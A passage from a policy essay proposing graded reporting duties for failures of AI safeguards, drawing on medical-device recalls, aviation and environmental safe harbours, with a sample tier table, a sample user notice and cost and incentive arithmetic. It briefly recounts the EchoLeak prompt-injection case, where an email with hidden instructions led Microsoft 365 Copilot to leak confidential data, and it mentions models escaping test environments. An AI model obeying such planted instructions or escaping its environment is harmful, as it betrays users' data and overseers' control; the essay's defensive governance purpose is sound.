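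The regulations also don't make clear whether the probability that counts is one person's risk of injury or the chance that anybody is injured. On the more pessimistic assumption, the broken crisis response poses a risk of one in 1,000 to one person, but the chance that somebody is injured is 45%. The FDA put Dexcom's silent glucose receivers in Class I although customers had reported the fault in only 0.015% of them, so it evidently doesn't require a high risk to the typical user. An AI regulator would have to specify which probability it meant, because different officials could otherwise give very different grades to companies with hundreds of millions of users.

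A more serious problem is that the classes don't account for how many people could die at once. If the attack in the first row would kill 10,000 people, the expected toll is five deaths (10,000 divided by 2,000). Yet the classifier gap is in Class II because an attack is unlikely, while a faulty device that will probably kill one patient is in Class I. The FDA's approach suits products that injure people one at a time, so a scheme for AI needs a separate test for catastrophes.

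The grade should also change as evidence arrives. Anthropic's search of old transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse, which is a reason to lower an initial grade. But Anthropic could search only after it found the gap, so waiting for the result would have delayed a warning.

### Where the medical comparison breaks down

Much of the medical system transfers well to AI safeguards. A regulator can grade a fault by the harm it could cause, without waiting for an injury, and a company can warn customers before anyone has settled the grade. The main differences concern repair, attackers, standards and evidence.

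An AI company can often repair a hosted safeguard for every customer within minutes, without tracing buyers or checking whether they installed the repair. Many faults will be over before a warning could reach anyone, so records matter more than recall letters for short faults. But central control also means that one bad update can remove a safeguard from everyone at once, whereas a manufacturing defect may affect only some batches. Models that people download and run themselves are more like devices, except that the developer may not know who has them.

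An AI disclosure scheme can't assume, as medical rules mostly do, that a more dangerous fault calls for a wider public warning. The foam in a breathing machine breaks down at the same rate whether or not the manufacturer announces it. But attackers adapt, so the probability of harm from a missing bioweapons classifier depends partly on who hears that it is missing.

Few AI safeguards have a published performance baseline. A company may say that it uses classifiers without saying what share of harmful requests they catch. If the classifiers then get worse, nobody outside the company can tell whether the change is material, and staff may disagree about it.

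Companies could fix this by declaring a level and testing against it. Suppose a company declares that its classifier catches 95% of a standard set of harmful requests, and tests it on 200 of them every day. The company should expect about ten misses a day. If it investigates whenever there are 17 or more, random variation will cause a false alarm on about 2% of days, or once every six weeks. If the true catch rate falls to 90%, the company will investigate on about four days in five. It would need to change the test set regularly, because a classifier can keep passing old tests while attackers find new ways around it.

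Harm from an AI fault is also hard to trace. A hospital can examine the pump that injured a patient, but someone may misuse a chatbot's answer months after receiving it, and it may not occur to anyone to look for the conversation.

By then the conversation may have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. A company with those rules that discovered an eleven-month gap in a classifier's coverage could search only about the last month of ordinary conversations. The two-year period wouldn't help much, because a classifier that is off detects no violations, and most of the conversations investigators need would be deleted after 30 days.

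Some customers have agreements under which the company keeps no data by default, and privacy is a good reason to keep less. As a compromise, a company could preserve its remaining logs as soon as it suspects a fault, though this wouldn't recover anything it had already deleted.

### A sample scheme

The scheme below is an illustration. Its time limits come mostly from rules in other industries, and nobody has tested it on AI companies.

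Before release, a company would list each safeguard that its safety claims depend on. It would declare what share of traffic the safeguard should check, what share of standard test cases it should catch, and how long the product may run without it. Airlines already keep similar lists of what may be out of order on an aircraft. A fault would be any drop below a declared level, and the company would grade it in one of three tiers.

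| | Critical | Serious | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | The fault could contribute to many deaths, and no independent safeguard of similar strength still works | The fault could contribute to a death or serious injury, or to many deaths if another layer also failed | The safeguard is below its declared level, but serious harm is unlikely |
| Example | A classifier gap like Anthropic's | A failing crisis response | A 20-minute outage of a homework chatbot's violence filter |
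| Regulator | First notice within 24 hours, details within 72 | Within 72 hours | Summary of the log every three months |
| Deployers | Private notice within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | An automatic signal with each affected answer |
| Users | A warning if they can act on it without attackers gaining more | Within 24 hours, unless the company has repaired the fault by then | No individual notice |
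| Public | Within 30 days of the repair, unless an official approves a delay | Within 30 days of the repair | Yearly totals |

The critical tier has no minimum probability of harm. Whether a fault is critical depends on the worst plausible result and on which layers still work, both of which engineers can judge on the first day. This avoids the problem with the FDA's classes, which give an unlikely catastrophe a middling grade. Some critical reports will therefore concern faults that were never likely to hurt anyone, but this seems acceptable if such faults are rare and the first report is short.

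A company unsure which of two tiers applied would choose the higher one and could lower it later with an explanation. The time limits would start when staff were reasonably certain of the fault, or five days after the first credible sign of it, whichever came first. This would give staff time to rule out false alarms, but they could gain little by investigating slowly.

Anthropic said only that it repaired the classifier gap in April 2026. If it had found and repaired the gap at 9 a.m. on 1 April, the graded duty would have required it to tell a regulator by 9 a.m. on 2 April and provide the details by 4 April. It would have had to tell the public by 1 May, three and a half months earlier than it did.

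### What a notice would contain

The regulator's version would give the safeguard's name and declared level, when the fault began and when staff noticed it, how many people and messages it affected, which other layers were working, and what the company had done so far. Much of this could go on the OECD form, with the date and the names of the system and company made compulsory. The form already lists "failure to act" as a way an AI system can contribute to an incident, which suits a safeguard that failed to respond.

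The form also has an optional field for steps to reproduce the incident. An engineer at another company may need those steps to check for the same fault. If the safeguard protects third parties, an attacker could also use them, so they belong only in the private version.

Users need much less. On 4 June, the companion app could send its users this message:

> Our app is not reliably offering crisis support in long conversations. If you are thinking about suicide, don't rely on the app for help. In the US, you can call or text 988 at any time. We expect to fix this by 1 July and will write to you when it is working again.

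The message describes the fault, the danger and what to do, and omits the kind of reassurance that the EU prohibits in recall notices.

### The log and the closing report

The log of minor faults would record when each fault started and ended, how many messages it affected, and why staff graded it as minor. American device makers already keep records like this for corrections they don't report.

Someone has to decide whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. For a log, total exposure is probably more useful than the number of entries. If a filter fails for 20 minutes on each of ten days, the company should add the outages together and ask whether a single 200-minute outage would still be minor.

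The log should also record the share of traffic affected. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* recommends estimating exposure and harm separately, because otherwise a more harmful system looks the same as a more widely used one. For example, a company with 40 short outages that affected 0.01% of its messages has a better record than one with four outages that affected 2%.

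For critical and serious faults, the company would send a closing report within 60 days of the repair, the period that the EU's code of practice allows for final incident reports. The report would explain the cause, why nobody noticed sooner, what the search for harm covered and how the company tested the repair. It would go to everyone who received the first warning, so that they know they can rely on the safeguard again.

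Investigators need more than a description of what happened, as a flaw called EchoLeak shows. Ezell and colleagues describe how a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, but the public notices described the event without the details that would explain why the assistant complied. To judge whether the fix was adequate, investigators would need logs of what the assistant received and wrote, its reasoning, and records of the defences before and after the fix. A company could share these with a regulator without publishing them.

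An outsider should also confirm that a critical fault is over. The FRONTIER Act has a usable procedure for this. After a verifier reports a problem, the developer has seven days to describe its corrective actions, and the verifier then has seven days to give its opinion on their adequacy. The government must receive both within 21 days after the developer gets the report.

### Cost and too many reports

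The reporting work looks modest for a large developer. Suppose it records 200 minor faults a year at one hour each, reports ten serious faults at 40 hours each and reports one critical fault at 400 hours. That comes to 1,000 hours, about half of an employee's working year. The daily tests would cost more than the reporting, but a company that relies on a classifier should be testing it anyway. A small business that builds an app on someone else's model could have a lighter duty, mainly to pass on warnings and report faults in safeguards it added itself.

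Duplicate rules could be a greater burden than the reports themselves. Wei and Heim note that 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements for cybersecurity incidents, some of which overlap. As a remedy, they describe the US Coast Guard's single contact point for events such as chemical spills and railway accidents, which passes each report to the agencies that need it. AI companies could likewise file one report with a central office, which would share it.

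Too many reports could be a worse problem than the expense of reporting, because officials may miss the important ones. *Congress moves at tech pace* raises this concern about the FRONTIER Act. If every time a model escapes its test environment counts as a loss of control, developers may have to report escapes constantly, because no networked test environment is perfectly secure. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) makes filtering part of any reporting system so that spurious reports don't hide the valuable ones.

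In the sample scheme, most of this filtering would happen through the log, because regulators would see only summaries of minor faults. But a company could then hide a serious fault by calling it minor. Auditors could check for this by reading a random sample of entries. If ten of 200 entries belonged in a higher tier, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only one entry were misgraded, the sample would miss it 75% of the time, so auditors should also read every entry about the most important safeguards.

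Vague tiers would make evasion easier. Wei and Heim describe American car makers that faced unclear rules about which defect documents they had to give the road safety regulator. Manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety, and one later recalled cars for the problem it had dismissed. Levels that a company has declared in advance would leave less room for dispute.

### Would companies be incriminating themselves?

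A company that reports a fault gives evidence to regulators and people who might sue it. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if opponents in a lawsuit could not obtain the reports. Lawmakers can respond with a safe harbour, which spares people some penalties if they report promptly.

Aviation has the best-known example, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions aviation's limited immunity as a way to encourage voluntary reports. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs a confidential reporting system for the FAA. With some exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports to punish the people who sent them. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can also usually avoid a fine or suspension. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, and they have given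 investigators information about hazards that they could not get elsewhere.

Confidentiality and an independent operator don't guarantee participation. The American railway regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. AI developers could easily stay out too, because they compete fiercely, are reluctant to share technical information, and mostly lack the unions that help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. This is a good reason to combine a safe harbour with a legal duty instead of relying on voluntary participation.

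Environmental law offers a model for companies. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, a company can avoid the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of a violation. It must find the violation through its own systematic checks, disclose it within 21 days and normally correct it within 60. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations to the agency later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Some of them may have been trying harder already, so the policy probably doesn't account for all of the improvement.

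A safe harbour for AI could work similarly. A company that found a fault itself and reported it on time would not be fined for the fault, but the regulator could fine it for reporting late, lying or failing to make repairs. Injured people could still sue, because otherwise a company could avoid paying for the harm it caused just by reporting the fault.

Forgiving faults weakens accountability. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely succeed at both teaching an industry and punishing its members, because each aim calls for a different design. The sample scheme is meant to separate the two aims by punishing concealment more than the fault itself. Companies might still suspect that a regulator with both powers would use what it learned against them.

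### The incentive not to look

If a duty begins when a company knows about a fault, the company can avoid the duty by not checking for faults or by keeping poor records. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately document less when they fear incident records will be used in lawsuits.

The incentive not to look for faults could be strong. Suppose disclosing a fault would cost a company $5 million in lost business, and outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering it on their own. If the company doesn't look, its expected cost is 10% of what it would lose if outsiders exposed the fault, so looking makes financial sense only if exposure would cost more than $50 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation wouldn't change the decision, though damage to the company's reputation might.

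If evaluators inside the company raised the chance of discovery to 50%, looking for degraded safeguards would pay once exposure cost more than $10 million. If a safe harbour also halved the cost of disclosure, the threshold would fall to $5 million. Many companies will look anyway because they don't want people to get hurt, so the duty matters most for companies that need another reason to look.

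Evidence from data breaches suggests that reporting duties can work, but that companies will use gaps in them. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring firms to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly by deterring careless practices. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw data breach complaints fall by 13.1%.

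The sample scheme would require a company to look for faults by running its daily tests and keeping the results. A missing result would itself be a fault to record. The regulator could also set higher penalties for faults that went unnoticed for a long time, to discourage companies from remaining ignorant of them.

Daily tests can still miss a fault if the company tests the wrong part of its system. Anthropic's classifiers were working for its customers throughout the eleven months, so a test sent through the customers' route would have passed every day. A company would need to list every route to its models, including those for contractors and its own staff, and send test requests through each one. It should also compare the number of messages the model answered with the number the classifier checked. With Anthropic's contractor traffic included, those numbers would have differed by about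 133 million.
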